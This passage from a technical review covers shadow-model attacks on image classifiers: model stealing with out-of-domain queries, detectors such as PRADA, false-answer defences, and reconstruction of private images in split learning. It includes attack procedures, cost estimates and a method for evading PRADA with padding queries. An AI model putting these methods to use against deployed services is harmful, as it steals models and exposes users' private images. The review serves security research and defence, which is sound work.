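In both studies, the shadow models and the targets were trained on ImageNet, so neither study tested the defence against an out-of-domain shadow model. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) has a more suitable design, using four of the DUMB cases to test adversarially trained deepfake detectors against attackers whose dataset, architecture or both differ from the defender's.

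A defender with access to the target's gradients can search directly for successful perturbations within the bound instead of testing every possible shadow dataset, because perturbations made on any shadow model must stay within the same bound. If the search finds a successful perturbation for 40% of images, the target is vulnerable on at least those images, even if perturbations made on an SVHN shadow model succeed on only 5%. A transfer test then shows how much of this weakness an attacker with only a shadow model can exploit. If transfer succeeds on images where the direct search failed, the search was too weak, and the defender should improve it before relying on the result.

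## Copying a target with out-of-domain queries, and detecting those queries

In model extraction, an attacker who lacks in-domain data can send the target out-of-domain inputs, record its answers and train the shadow model to reproduce them. For example, a handwriting model's answers to street-view digits carry information about how it classifies handwriting that the images alone do not. Researchers have copied image classifiers using unrelated photographs, in some tests losing only a few percentage points of accuracy. The mismatch also helps the model's owner detect the attack, because the queries look different from those of most customers.

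### What the attacker learns from an answer

Let F(x) be the target's posteriors for an input x, and G(x) the shadow model's. After sending B queries, the attacker usually trains the shadow model to minimise

loss = −(1/B) Σᵢ Σₖ F(xᵢ)ₖ · log G(xᵢ)ₖ

where i runs over the queries and k over the classes. This is ordinary cross-entropy with the target's posteriors in place of the correct labels, so the attacker's images don't need labels. If the target returns only its top class, F is 1 for that class and 0 for the others.

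Suppose the attacker converts a house-number 7 to a small greyscale image and sends it to an MNIST model. The table shows invented posteriors for the target and for two possible shadow models:

| | Target | Shadow model A | Shadow model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior for 7 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Posterior for 1 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Posterior for 9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Loss against the label "7" | | 0.11 | 0.48 |
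| Loss against the target's posteriors | | 1.20 | 0.88 |

Training on SVHN labels would favour model A, but training on the target's outputs favours model B. The attacker already knew that the image showed a 7, and also learns from the output that the target scores this shape as fairly similar to a 1. If a 7 with a longer top bar gets a posterior of 0.95, the target's classification probably depends on the length of the bar, and the shadow model can apply the same rule to handwriting.

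Some of the information is useless for this purpose. The 0.28 for "1" may come from the edge of a neighbouring house number, which never appears in MNIST. The attacker also computes the loss only on their own queries, although they want the copy to work on handwriting.

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple classifier to explain when out-of-domain answers help. The classifier separates points on a plane along the line y = αx, and its users only submit points with x between 20 and 80. If the boundary is the same straight line everywhere, the attacker can work out α from two points, even if both lie outside the users' range. If the boundary changes direction once on each side of that range, an attacker who doesn't know where the range lies has to estimate five parameters from at least six points. With one more change on each side, the attacker has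 to estimate nine parameters and needs at least ten points. Out-of-domain queries therefore help to the extent that the target follows the same rules outside its domain as inside it.

### Starting from a few digits

In an early version of the attack, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a copy in order to fool the target with adversarial examples. Their target was an MNIST model that MetaMind, an online service, had trained for them, and it returned only labels. They first tried random noise as queries, but the copies learned nothing useful. They then used this procedure:

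1. Collect a small set of digits and ask the target to label them.
2. Train the shadow model on these labels.
3. For each image, make a new one by moving every pixel a small step in the direction that most changes the shadow model's output for the assigned label.
4. Ask the target to label the new images, add them to the set and train again.

Papernot and colleagues compared a starting set of 150 images from the MNIST test set with one of 100 digits they wrote on a laptop trackpad, which makes the second set mildly out-of-domain. Each round doubles the set, so the 100 digits become 6,400 after six rounds.

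| Starting set | Copy's accuracy on MNIST | Adversarial examples that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST test digits | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 trackpad digits | 67.00% | 78.72% |

In the last column, each pixel can change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a large perturbation. The target was 94.97% accurate on clean digits, so its ordinary mistakes explain little of these rates. The trackpad set was smaller as well as from a different source, so its size may explain part of the difference in copy accuracy. The copy trained on that set was still improving, from 56.95% to 67.00% in the last round, while the other had levelled off at about 80%.

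Neither copy would be much use as a replacement for the target. Classifiers trained only on SVHN, with no queries to the target, reach 59% to 82.4% accuracy on MNIST. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defence against copying, notes that this method generally produces much less accurate copies than other methods do, because it aims to approximate the target's decision boundaries. Accuracy matters less for fooling the target. When Papernot and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign model, a copy with 60% accuracy produced adversarial examples that transferred at least as well as those from copies with 71% accuracy.

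In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) later improved the procedure by tuning the copy's training and varying the directions in which they changed the images. With ten real images of each digit and about 100,000 queries, their copy agreed with an MNIST target on 97.9% of test images, compared with 95.1% for the original method. They concluded that the attacker still needs some real images to reach high agreement.

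### Copying with unrelated photographs

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) describes an attack that does without the in-domain starting set. The attacker does not know the target's training data, its architecture or what its classes mean. They send the target many varied photographs and train a copy on the posteriors it returns. Orekondy and colleagues estimated that a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service could cost as little as 30 dollars.

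In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), Atli, Szyller and colleagues repeated three earlier experiments and added two targets. They sent each target 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each class.

| Target's data | Classes also in ImageNet | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Share of accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech, 256 kinds of object | 42% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 97% |
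| 200 bird species | 1% | 77.2% | 70.9% | 92% |
| Retina scans, 5 stages of disease | None | 71.1% | 53.5% | 75% |
| 43 traffic signs | None | 98.1% | 94.8% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.6% | 88.2% | 93% |

The original experiments recovered 96%, 89% and 82% of the target's accuracy on the first three datasets, so the attack replicates fairly well. The queries don't seem to need to share classes with the target, since the traffic-sign copy was as successful as the Caltech copy.

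However, the targets and copies had also all started from networks trained on ImageNet, so the queries came from the dataset on which both had learned their basic features. When Atli and colleagues attacked smaller targets trained from scratch, the copies did much worse, reaching 54.5% accuracy on traffic signs, against 91.5% for the target, and 61.4% on CIFAR-10, against 84.5%. Those targets also differed from the copies in architecture and training method, so the lack of shared pretraining may not be the only reason for the drop. But an ImageNet-trained copy with a different architecture still reached 90.1% on traffic signs and 82.9% on CIFAR-10 when copying the pretrained targets, which suggests that a different architecture alone lowers accuracy much less.

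Owners of small digit classifiers often train them from scratch, so the high figures for pretrained targets are a poor guide to how well an attacker could copy such a classifier.

### Choosing the queries

Some unrelated photographs make better queries than others. When Atli and colleagues used retina scans to query the other four targets, the copies were only 3.9% to 41.9% accurate. Retina scans all look similar, so they probably trigger few of the features that a target uses to tell birds or vehicles apart. SVHN is more like the retina scans than like ImageNet in this respect because it contains only digits, although those digits cover all the classes of an MNIST model.

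An attacker can look for gaps in the query data by counting how many queries the target assigns to each class. The CIFAR-10 target classified few ImageNet photographs as "deer" or "horse", and the copy did worst on these classes. Its accuracy on horses was 79%, compared with 96% for the target. Atli and colleagues expect a realistic attacker to add images for the underrepresented classes.

Posteriors were also more useful than labels in most of the tests:

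| Target's data | Copy's accuracy with posteriors | Copy's accuracy with labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Retina scans | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Traffic signs | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.1% | 53.6% |

Atli and colleagues attribute the differences to the number of classes, because a single label conveys relatively less information when there are more classes. This fits the results for Caltech and the birds. It doesn't explain why the copy lost 17.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but less than one point on traffic signs, which have 43. The accuracies with posteriors also differ from those in the earlier experiments, for example 71.1% instead of 88.2% on CIFAR-10, so the two columns are comparable only with each other.

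### How much the copy owes to out-of-domain answers

Shafran and colleagues measured how much out-of-domain queries help attackers who already have some in-domain data. Their main target was a CIFAR-10 model with 95.54% accuracy. The attacker could send 50,000 queries, equal to the number of training images. Some of these queries were training images, and the rest came from another source.

| In-domain images | Other queries | Copy's accuracy with labels only | Copy's accuracy with posteriors |
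|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Random pixels | 26.43% | 47.24% |
| 500 | SVHN | 68.14% | 75.33% |
| 5,000 | Random pixels | 81.31% | 82.56% |

An attacker with 5,000 in-domain images and no other queries reached 79.21%. Adding about 49,500 street-view digits to 500 in-domain images therefore worked almost as well as having ten times as many in-domain images, even though the target classifies animals and vehicles. Posteriors helped most when the attacker had few in-domain images and the other queries looked least like them.

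The benefit of out-of-domain queries shrinks as the attacker's in-domain data grows. According to Shafran and colleagues, these queries improved the copy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it. With half of the training data and no other queries, the copy was already 92.09% accurate.

To check that the improvement came from the target's answers, Shafran and colleagues modified the target to return a false answer whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. They drew the false answers from distributions that resembled the target's normal outputs, but shuffled the classes. Similar images usually received the same false class, so the attacker couldn't remove the errors by averaging. The copy's accuracy fell close to that of a copy made with only the in-domain images, and sometimes below it, because the copy had partly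 learned the false answers. The effect was weaker on a text task, where the attacker's sentences shared many words with the target's data and the target was often confident about them.

The experiment is good evidence that the copy depends on the target's answers to out-of-domain queries. It is much weaker evidence that an owner can withhold those answers, because the modified target also gave false answers to ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The next table shows how often this happened with the target's ordinary confidence scores and with softened scores. The researchers used softened scores because these better separated out-of-domain queries from ordinary ones.

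| Confidence threshold | False answers, ordinary scores | Target's accuracy | False answers, softened scores | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% | 0% | 95.5% |
| 75% | 2.5% | 94.5% | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 93.2% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 6.5% | 92.0% | 40.5% | 60.4% |
| 99% | 10.6% | 88.9% | 99.7% | 2.3% |

At the strictest setting, almost nothing is left to copy, so the attack's failure there means little. Shafran and colleagues also acknowledge that low thresholds do little harm to either the target or the attack. They present the modified target as a way to measure leakage and leave the design of a practical defence to others.

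### When the target becomes a labelling service

An attacker with enough in-domain images gains little by querying the target instead of having a person label the images. Shafran and colleagues trained copies on the target's posteriors, on its labels and on the correct labels. All three copies were about equally accurate, and with 30% of the training data they also learned at about the same speed. With 5% of the data, posteriors gave the attacker some advantage.

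The attack saves money only if querying the target costs less than labelling the data. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a commercial service would label all of CIFAR-10 for $2,000 to $2,400. An attacker who needs only 3,000 in-domain images could therefore pay the target up to 80 cents per answer and still spend no more than labelling the dataset would cost. Some attacks use no real images and instead train a generator to produce inputs on which the copy and the target disagree. One such attack takes about 20 million queries, so it would save money only if each answer cost less than 0.012 cents. A survey by He and colleagues found that Amazon charged $1,300 per million queries. At that price, the generator attack would cost $26,000, and the 100,000 queries in the experiments of Atli and colleagues would cost $130.

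The comparison with labelling services doesn't hold for medical images, where expert labels are expensive, as Shafran and colleagues note. It also assumes that the attacker cares more about accuracy than about agreement with the target, because an attacker can't learn the target's mistakes from correct labels.

### Detecting individual queries

Atli and colleagues tested whether the target's owner could recognise the attacker's photographs. They used a network pretrained on ImageNet to extract features from each image, then trained a logistic regression on those features to separate the target's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. The owner can place this detector in front of the target and check each query separately, so spreading the queries over many accounts doesn't help the attacker.

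| Target's data | ImageNet queries detected | Honest queries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Retina scans | 99% | 1% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 4% |
| Birds | 93% | 7% |
| Caltech | 63% | 44% |

The results were almost the same when the attacker used OpenImages, another large collection of photographs, on which the detector had not been trained. We would expect the detector to fail on Caltech, because 42% of Caltech's classes also appear in ImageNet, which makes the attacker's data resemble the target's. On Caltech, two of the three existing detection methods that Atli and colleagues tested caught more of the attacker's queries, 87% and 88%, but they also flagged 44% of honest ones. When set to flag 5% of honest queries, the three methods caught only 5% to 13% of the attacker's.

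An attacker with unlabelled in-domain images would be even harder to detect, because their queries would look like those of any other customer. Atli and colleagues expect every detector of this kind to fail against such an attacker, whom they consider realistic because search engines and data vendors offer images from almost any field. Better query data therefore both improves the copy and hides the attack. But an attack can be effective even when it is easy to detect. The traffic-sign copy recovered 97% of the target's accuracy with queries that the detector would have caught 99% of the time.

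Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be a problem for a busy service. If honest users send a million queries, the detector flags 10,000 of them. It also misses about 1,000 of an attacker's 100,000 queries, though these are probably too few to make a good copy.

The real false-alarm rate may be higher, because the honest users in this test sent only images from the target's own test set. If a customer of a handwriting service photographs a house number to see whether the service can read it, the detector cannot distinguish this query from one sent by an attacker using SVHN. An owner should therefore measure false alarms on a sample of real customer queries, including blurred images, writing in unusual pens and inputs from new customers.

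### Detecting patterns in a series of queries

PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues proposed, ignores what the images show and looks at the distances between one customer's queries. It works as follows:

1. For each new query, measure its distance to the customer's earlier queries that the target assigned to the same class, and record the smallest distance. To save memory, compare it only with a selection of those queries.
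2. Once there are more than 100 recorded distances, remove those more than three standard deviations from the mean.
3. Compute the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which is close to 1 when the values follow a bell curve.
4. Raise an alarm if W is below a threshold.

Natural images from one source tend to produce distances that roughly follow a bell curve. In the attack of Papernot and colleagues, each artificial image lies a fixed step away from an earlier one, so some distances occur far too often to fit that curve. With a threshold of 0.96, PRADA detected this attack on an MNIST model after 120 queries, 20 after the attacker sent the first artificial image. It raised no false alarms on that model.

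But PRADA doesn't detect out-of-domain queries as such. In its evaluation, some honest customers sent the MNIST model USPS digits and others sent random pixels, and PRADA flagged neither group. This spares honest users with unusual inputs from false alarms, but an attacker who sends natural images from another dataset would probably escape detection too. Atli and colleagues confirm that the method isn't designed for attacks like Knockoff Nets.

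PRADA can also raise false alarms for honest customers. Juuti and colleagues simulated a car that photographs the same road sign repeatedly as it approaches. Consecutive photographs were very similar, so the distances between them didn't follow a bell curve. To avoid false alarms on the traffic-sign model, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.87, but PRADA missed one of their own attacks at that setting. At 0.94, it detected that attack after 440 queries but raised many false alarms for the car.

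The reported false-alarm rates are the share of 50-query groups that contain at least one false alarm. For the traffic-sign model, the rate was 0.6% at a threshold of 0.90. At that rate, a customer who sends 6,000 queries, or 120 groups, would average about 0.7 groups with a false alarm.

An attacker who knows about PRADA can hide the pattern by adding harmless queries. For the attack of Papernot and colleagues on MNIST, this took 14,274 queries on top of the original 1,600. That makes the attack about ten times as expensive, but at Amazon's price it would still cost only about 21 dollars.

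### Giving false answers

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, proposed to answer suspicious queries incorrectly, so that the attacker trains on bad data. The owner trains a second model f̂ to give wrong answers, by penalising it for assigning a high probability to the correct class. For each query x, the service returns a mixture of the real model f and this second model:

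answer = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · f̂(x), where α = 1 / (1 + e^(1000(m − τ)))

Here m is the real model's highest posterior and τ is the threshold. The factor of 1,000 makes the change from real to false answers very abrupt as m falls below τ. With τ = 0.80, a query with m = 0.81 has an α of about 0.00005 and gets almost exactly the real answer. At m = 0.79, α is about 0.99995 and the answer is almost entirely false. The house-number 7 from the first example, with a highest posterior of 0.62, would receive a false answer.

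The defence relies on the target having low confidence in unfamiliar inputs, but targets are often confident about them. Shafran and colleagues found that their undefended CIFAR-10 model was more than 90% confident on 59% of random-pixel images. Atli and colleagues tested a plain confidence threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest queries. It caught between 5% and 77% of ImageNet queries, depending on the target. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore also train the target to give every class the same probability on a set of unrelated images.

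They tested the defence on four targets, with 50,000 queries against each. For example, the attacker sent EMNIST letters to an MNIST model and CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 model. The defence lowered the copies' accuracy by up to 40% and the target's own accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On a dataset of 17 kinds of flower, the copy was 14.3% accurate under this defence and 63.6% accurate under Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that distorts the answers to all queries.

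In that flower comparison, however, honest users lost much more accuracy. In both cases the owner had set the defence so that the target was about 91% accurate, compared with 98.2% without a defence. The advantage was also smaller against artificial queries like those of Papernot and colleagues. When the attacker trained only on labels, the new defence was about as good as Prediction Poisoning or slightly better.

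The choice of unrelated training images may also have helped the defence. The MNIST target was trained on handwritten Japanese characters and then attacked with handwritten letters, so the queries resembled images it had learned to reject. A test of the defence against SVHN queries should leave street-view digits out of the target's training.

Kariyappa and Qureshi discuss attackers who adapt to the defence, but don't test any. An attacker might keep only high-confidence answers, since the real model gives those. The researchers reply that few out-of-domain queries would pass this filter, and that the owner could give the false answers equally high confidence. An attacker whose images share the target's classes could instead discard answers that give the wrong class, such as any answer other than 7 for a house-number 7. This would also remove some of the target's real mistakes, but the remaining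 posteriors should be mostly genuine. An attacker with letters or clothing couldn't do this, because none of the target's classes is correct for those images.

For honest users, a false answer is worse than a refusal because they don't know that anything is wrong. In the table of thresholds above, 2.5% of CIFAR-10 test images received false answers at a 75% threshold on ordinary scores. The target's accuracy fell by only one percentage point because it would have misclassified many of these images anyway, but users lose the low confidence score that would have warned them about those mistakes. The false answers are also concentrated among people whose data differs from the training set, such as those with unusual handwriting. Atli and colleagues similarly argue that deliberate false answers may be unacceptable in services that detect malware. An owner could instead refuse flagged queries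 or send them to a person for review.

### Which results can be compared

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and proposed a framework for comparing them. It sorts attacks by three things the attacker knows:

| Knowledge | Categories |
|---|---|
| Data | From the target's distribution; same subject but another distribution; unrelated; no real data |
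| Answers | Labels; posteriors; explanations or gradients |
| Architecture | Same as the target's; different |

This gives 24 combinations, and Oliynyk and colleagues argue that only attacks that share a combination can be compared. The most studied combination has at most 11 of the 47 papers, and a quarter of the combinations have none. Data with the same subject but a different distribution, such as SVHN for an MNIST target, is the least studied of the four types, although Oliynyk and colleagues suggest it may be the most realistic for attackers of image classifiers.

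By this standard, we can compare the original Knockoff Nets results with the replication by Atli and colleagues if we use the share of accuracy recovered, since the targets differed. We can't compare the 88.2% that Atli and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 with the 75.33% in the experiment by Shafran and colleagues, because the attacker in the latter had some of the target's training images, sent half as many queries, and used street-view digits instead of varied photographs. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) also runs Knockoff Nets, but its attacker queries the target with a fifth of the target's own dataset, so we can learn little from its results about out-of-domain queries.

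Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend reporting whether the models were pretrained, which the framework's 24 combinations leave out. Only 18 of the 47 papers reported this for the copy, and only seven for the target. Atli and colleagues got much worse copies when they attacked targets trained from scratch, so a result can be impossible to interpret without this information.

Transfer rates for adversarial examples are the hardest to compare, because they depend on how the attacker makes the perturbations and how large they are. The reviewed papers capped the change per pixel at values from 0.01 to 0.9. Papernot and colleagues' attack fooled their own MNIST target 84.24% of the time, but only 56.2% of the time when Juuti and colleagues repeated it with a different perturbation method against another MNIST model.

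Results on MNIST may also overstate how well attacks work on other targets. Oliynyk and colleagues found that attacks generally do better against MNIST models than against models for more complex data, and one attack that used noise as queries worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. To test SVHN queries against an MNIST target, an evaluator should report accuracy, agreement and the number of queries. They should also train the same network on SVHN's own labels, because only accuracy beyond that network's accuracy can be credited to the target's answers.

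## Reconstructing private images with a shadow model trained on other data

In split inference, the user's device runs a network's first layers and sends only their output to the server, which can try to reconstruct the user's image from it. A server that doesn't know the device's layers can use images to train shadow layers as a substitute. Attackers have recovered recognisable pictures even when the training images came from a different source. The mismatch made the reconstructions almost no worse for small photographs of objects, but considerably worse for faces.

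### Training a shadow of the hidden layers

Splitting a network saves the device time and battery power, and usually leaves it with only a few convolutional layers. He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, tested how well these layers hide the image. In the hardest case for the attacker, the server doesn't know the weights of the device's layers and can't send its own images through them. Let f₁ be these hidden layers, f₂ the layers on the server, and v = f₁(x₀) the values that the server receives for the user's image x₀. The attack has two steps:

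1. Train shadow layers g on m labelled images so that the server's own layers, which stay fixed, classify the images correctly: minimise (1/m) Σᵢ cross-entropy( f₂(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ).
2. Search for an image x that gives the observed values when it passes through the shadow layers: minimise ‖g(x) − v‖² + λ · TV(x).

TV is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth images. The attacker chooses a larger λ when the device runs more layers, because the values then contain less information about the image.

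The first objective measures only whether classifications are correct, and many different shadow layers can produce correct ones. Suppose the hidden layers send two numbers, a and b, and the server picks the class by checking whether a is larger than b. Shadow layers that add 2 to both numbers classify every image identically. If the server observes the values 3 and 1, the search finds an image for which the hidden layers would send 1 and −1. That image has the right class but may look quite different from the private one. A real server's layers use thousands of values, which narrows the range of shadow layers that would fit, but the attacker still can't be sure they have found the right ones.

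Data from another domain makes this worse. With in-domain data, the true layers f₁ nearly minimise the first objective, because the owner trained them to classify such images. They don't with SVHN data, because an MNIST network misclassifies most house numbers. Training would therefore push the shadow layers away from the true ones, towards layers that turn house numbers into values the server recognises as handwriting.

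### Results with and without queries

A server that can send its own images through the device's layers doesn't need a shadow model. It records the resulting values and trains an inverse network to turn them back into images. He et al. tried this with three kinds of image and measured the SSIM of the reconstructions. They considered any reconstruction scoring below 0.3 unrecognisable.

| Network and split point | Original training set | Other images, same distribution | Gaussian noise |
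|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first convolutional layer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| MNIST, second convolutional layer | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, first convolutional layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, fourth convolutional layer | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, sixth convolutional layer | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The attacker gained little or nothing from having the exact training images rather than similar ones. Using noise instead of images made reconstructions much worse at the deeper CIFAR-10 layers but not at the first, where the values still contain nearly all the information in the image. On MNIST, even an inverse network trained only on noise produced digits that scored above the 0.3 threshold.

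Without queries, the attack was much weaker. At the fourth CIFAR-10 layer, it reached an SSIM of only 0.18 with the original training set and 0.17 with other images from the same distribution, even though the attacker knew the architecture of the hidden layers. At the first layer, it reached 0.91 with either set, but only 0.16 when the attacker used other images and also had to guess the architecture. On MNIST, the same attacker reached 0.70 at the first layer and 0.32 at the second.

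### Can an owner hide the training distribution?

He et al. concluded that a server that can't query the hidden layers can't rebuild them unless it knows the distribution of the training data. They advised owners to train on data whose distribution attackers don't know. However, all their tests without queries used data from the same distribution as the training data, so they never tested this conclusion directly. In their tests with queries, the "different distribution" was Gaussian noise.

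Noise is a poor substitute for images from another domain. Each pixel of a noise image is independent of its neighbours, so an inverse network trained on noise can't learn to fill in a missing pixel from those around it. From photographs of almost anything, it could learn that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and that edges are continuous. The noise results are therefore probably close to the least successful an attacker would get, and training on SVHN images should work better against an MNIST network.

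The distribution is also hard to hide, because attackers can often learn it from what the service does or through domain inference. The advice is most useful when attackers can't obtain suitable images even if they know the distribution.

### Attacks with mismatched images

Later attacks address the weakness of the first objective by also comparing the transmitted values. Most target split learning, in which a client and a server train the network together. The client sends the values for each batch of training images, and the server returns the gradients the client needs to update its layers. The server therefore receives values for the whole private training set.

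*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) introduced FORA, an attack for a server that knows neither the client's architecture nor any private images. During the real training, the server trains its own shadow layers on public images until their outputs are statistically similar to the values the client sends. One part of the loss comes from a discriminator, a network trained to tell the two sets of values apart. The other part compares the averages of the two sets after several nonlinear transformations. The server then trains a network to invert the shadow layers and applies it to the client's values to reconstruct the private images. The attack needs no labels and doesn't interfere with the real training.

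To attack a network trained on CIFAR-10, the server used 5,000 images from CINIC-10, after removing those that came from CIFAR-10. To attack a network trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it used 10,000 faces from another collection, FFHQ. The comparison runs used the same number of images from the private dataset's test set.

| Private images | SSIM, mismatched images | SSIM, in-domain images | PSNR, mismatched images | PSNR, in-domain images |
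|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.830 | 0.832 | 22.2 dB | 22.8 dB |
| CelebA faces | 0.476 | 0.777 | 17.1 dB | 21.6 dB |

FFHQ and CelebA both contain only faces, so a difference in subject doesn't explain the difference between the two rows. The paper suggests that face datasets are more sensitive to how their makers sampled and aligned the pictures. If so, an attacker who guesses how the private pictures were cropped could recover some of the loss. CIFAR-10 contains both vehicles and animals. When the server attacked it using only vehicles, the SSIM fell only to 0.768, and using only animals, to 0.732. Missing half the subjects therefore harmed the attack less than switching to another collection of faces.

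An attacker uses images for two purposes, to imitate the hidden layers and to learn what a plausible private image looks like. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, in effect isolated the second by giving the server full knowledge of the hidden layers. Their attack searches only among images that a face generator can produce, and gradually adjusts the generator's internal features to match the observed values. They trained the generator on CelebA faces of other people or on FFHQ, and attacked a CelebA network:

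| Split point | SSIM, CelebA generator | SSIM, FFHQ generator | SSIM, total variation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.945 | 0.922 | 0.731 |
| Middle | 0.857 | 0.769 | 0.603 |
| Late | 0.697 | 0.537 | 0.310 |

The last column is the search method of He and colleagues, which uses no images. A generator trained on mismatched faces was much better than no generator, but the mismatch mattered more at later split points. We would expect this because the values at later split points reveal less about the image, so the attack has to rely more on what the generator learned about faces.

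Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023) developed SDAR in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*. It keeps the classification objective of He and colleagues and adds two discriminators. One pushes the shadow layers' outputs to resemble the client's, and the other pushes the reconstructions to resemble real images. On CIFAR-10, with in-domain data and 15 of the network's 20 layers on the client, the mean squared pixel error was 0.021 with the discriminators and 0.061 without them. So even when the data matches, a shadow model that classifies correctly can still imitate the client's hidden layers poorly.

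Zhu and colleagues tested a mild mismatch by removing classes from the server's half of CIFAR-100. The error was 0.022 with all 100 classes, 0.023 with five missing and 0.033 with ten missing. These averages appear to cover all the private images, most of which still belonged to classes the server had, so they may understate the error on the missing classes. SDAR can't use images from classes that the target lacks, because the server's layers have no correct output for them, so Zhu and colleagues couldn't use CIFAR-100 against a CIFAR-10 network. SVHN would meet this requirement against an MNIST network, but none of these studies tried that pair.

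### Shadow layers for adversarial examples

A server can also use shadow layers to fool the finished network. *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes such an attack, SLADV, for a version of split learning in which the client keeps both the first and the last layers. The server trains shadow input layers on unlabelled images, joins them to its own layers, and searches for the input perturbation that most changes the combined network's output. It needs only a few hundred to a few thousand images because it already has most of the network.

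The target was a CIFAR-10 network. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy it lost on perturbed images:

| Server's images | 128 images | 4,096 images | 4,096 images, honest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 14.1 | 27.8 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.3 | 29.9 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.3 | 35.2 | 15.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 15.5 | 34.8 | 14.8 |

Street-view digits worked almost as well as CIFAR-10 images, and CIFAR-100 worked better. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that early layers detect edges and textures in all kinds of images, which is also the explanation for why perturbations transfer between ordinary classifiers.

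But the first two columns of results depend on the server altering the gradients it returns so that the client's layers become more like the shadow layers. This also lowers the network's accuracy on clean images by about three percentage points. With unaltered gradients, the attack was less than half as effective. The perturbation could also change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is a large change if pixels run from 0 to 1. Fan and colleagues report no result for random noise of that size, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss is due to the shadow layers.

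The training method may also explain why the choice of images mattered so little. It compares the shadow layers' output for one of the server's images with the client's output for an unrelated private image. The shadow layers can reduce this difference by producing roughly the client's average output for every image, which they can learn from any kind of image. The small effect of using SVHN here is therefore weak evidence that SVHN would work in a reconstruction attack, because reconstruction requires distinguishing one image from another.

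### Recovering training images from a model's weights

Some shadow-model attacks reconstruct the images a classifier trained on, using only its published weights. Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, attacked classifiers that someone had adapted from a public network by training a new final part on 10 to 40 images. The attacker knows the training method and the number of images, and proceeds as follows:

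1. Draw a small set of images, train a shadow classifier on them in the same way as the target, and save its new weights together with the images.
2. Repeat this about 2.56 million times, which is feasible because each classifier trains so few weights on so few images.
3. Train a reconstructor, a network that takes the weights and a class as input and produces an image close to one of the training images of that class.
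4. Give the reconstructor the target's weights.

A reconstruction counts as successful if its pixel error is below the average distance between a dataset image and its nearest neighbour. A reconstructor could pass this test by luck if it produced a typical picture of the class, so Maciazek and Allison also measured how often reconstructions matched a set of images unrelated to the weights. They called this the false-positive rate.

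For the out-of-domain test, they trained the shadow classifiers on ten CIFAR-100 images with randomly assigned labels and attacked classifiers trained on ten CIFAR-10 images:

| Shadow data | Successful reconstructions | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, stricter threshold | 21.7% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.1% | 4.4% |

The first and last rows aren't directly comparable because their false-positive rates differ. But a looser threshold can only add successes, so at a false-positive rate of 4.4% the in-domain attack must succeed between 21.7% and 38.8% of the time. The mismatch therefore reduced successful reconstructions by between about a fifth and just over half. The public network had been trained on CIFAR-100, so it already handled the attacker's images well. The attack might work less well with images outside its training data.

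The attack depends on the training set being very small. With 40 CIFAR-10 images instead of ten, the in-domain version succeeded only 4.5% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1%. Maciazek and Allison used differentially private training to reduce the in-domain success rate to 1.5% at the same false-positive rate, but the noise this required lowered accuracy by over 30 percentage points with ten training images and by slightly more than 10 with 40. They didn't repeat this test with the CIFAR-100 reconstructor, and less noise might be enough to stop it.

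### Noise and deeper splits

Defences for transmitted values have rarely faced an attacker with mismatched images. The tests in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* are an exception, because FORA attacked the defended CIFAR-10 networks with CINIC-10 pictures. The table shows the strongest setting of each defence:

| Defence | Test accuracy | SSIM of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 0.830 |
| Training the values to be less correlated with the image | 69.7% | 0.563 |
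| Noise on the gradients (differential privacy) | 61.9% | 0.621 |
| Noise on the transmitted values | 70.6% | 0.394 |

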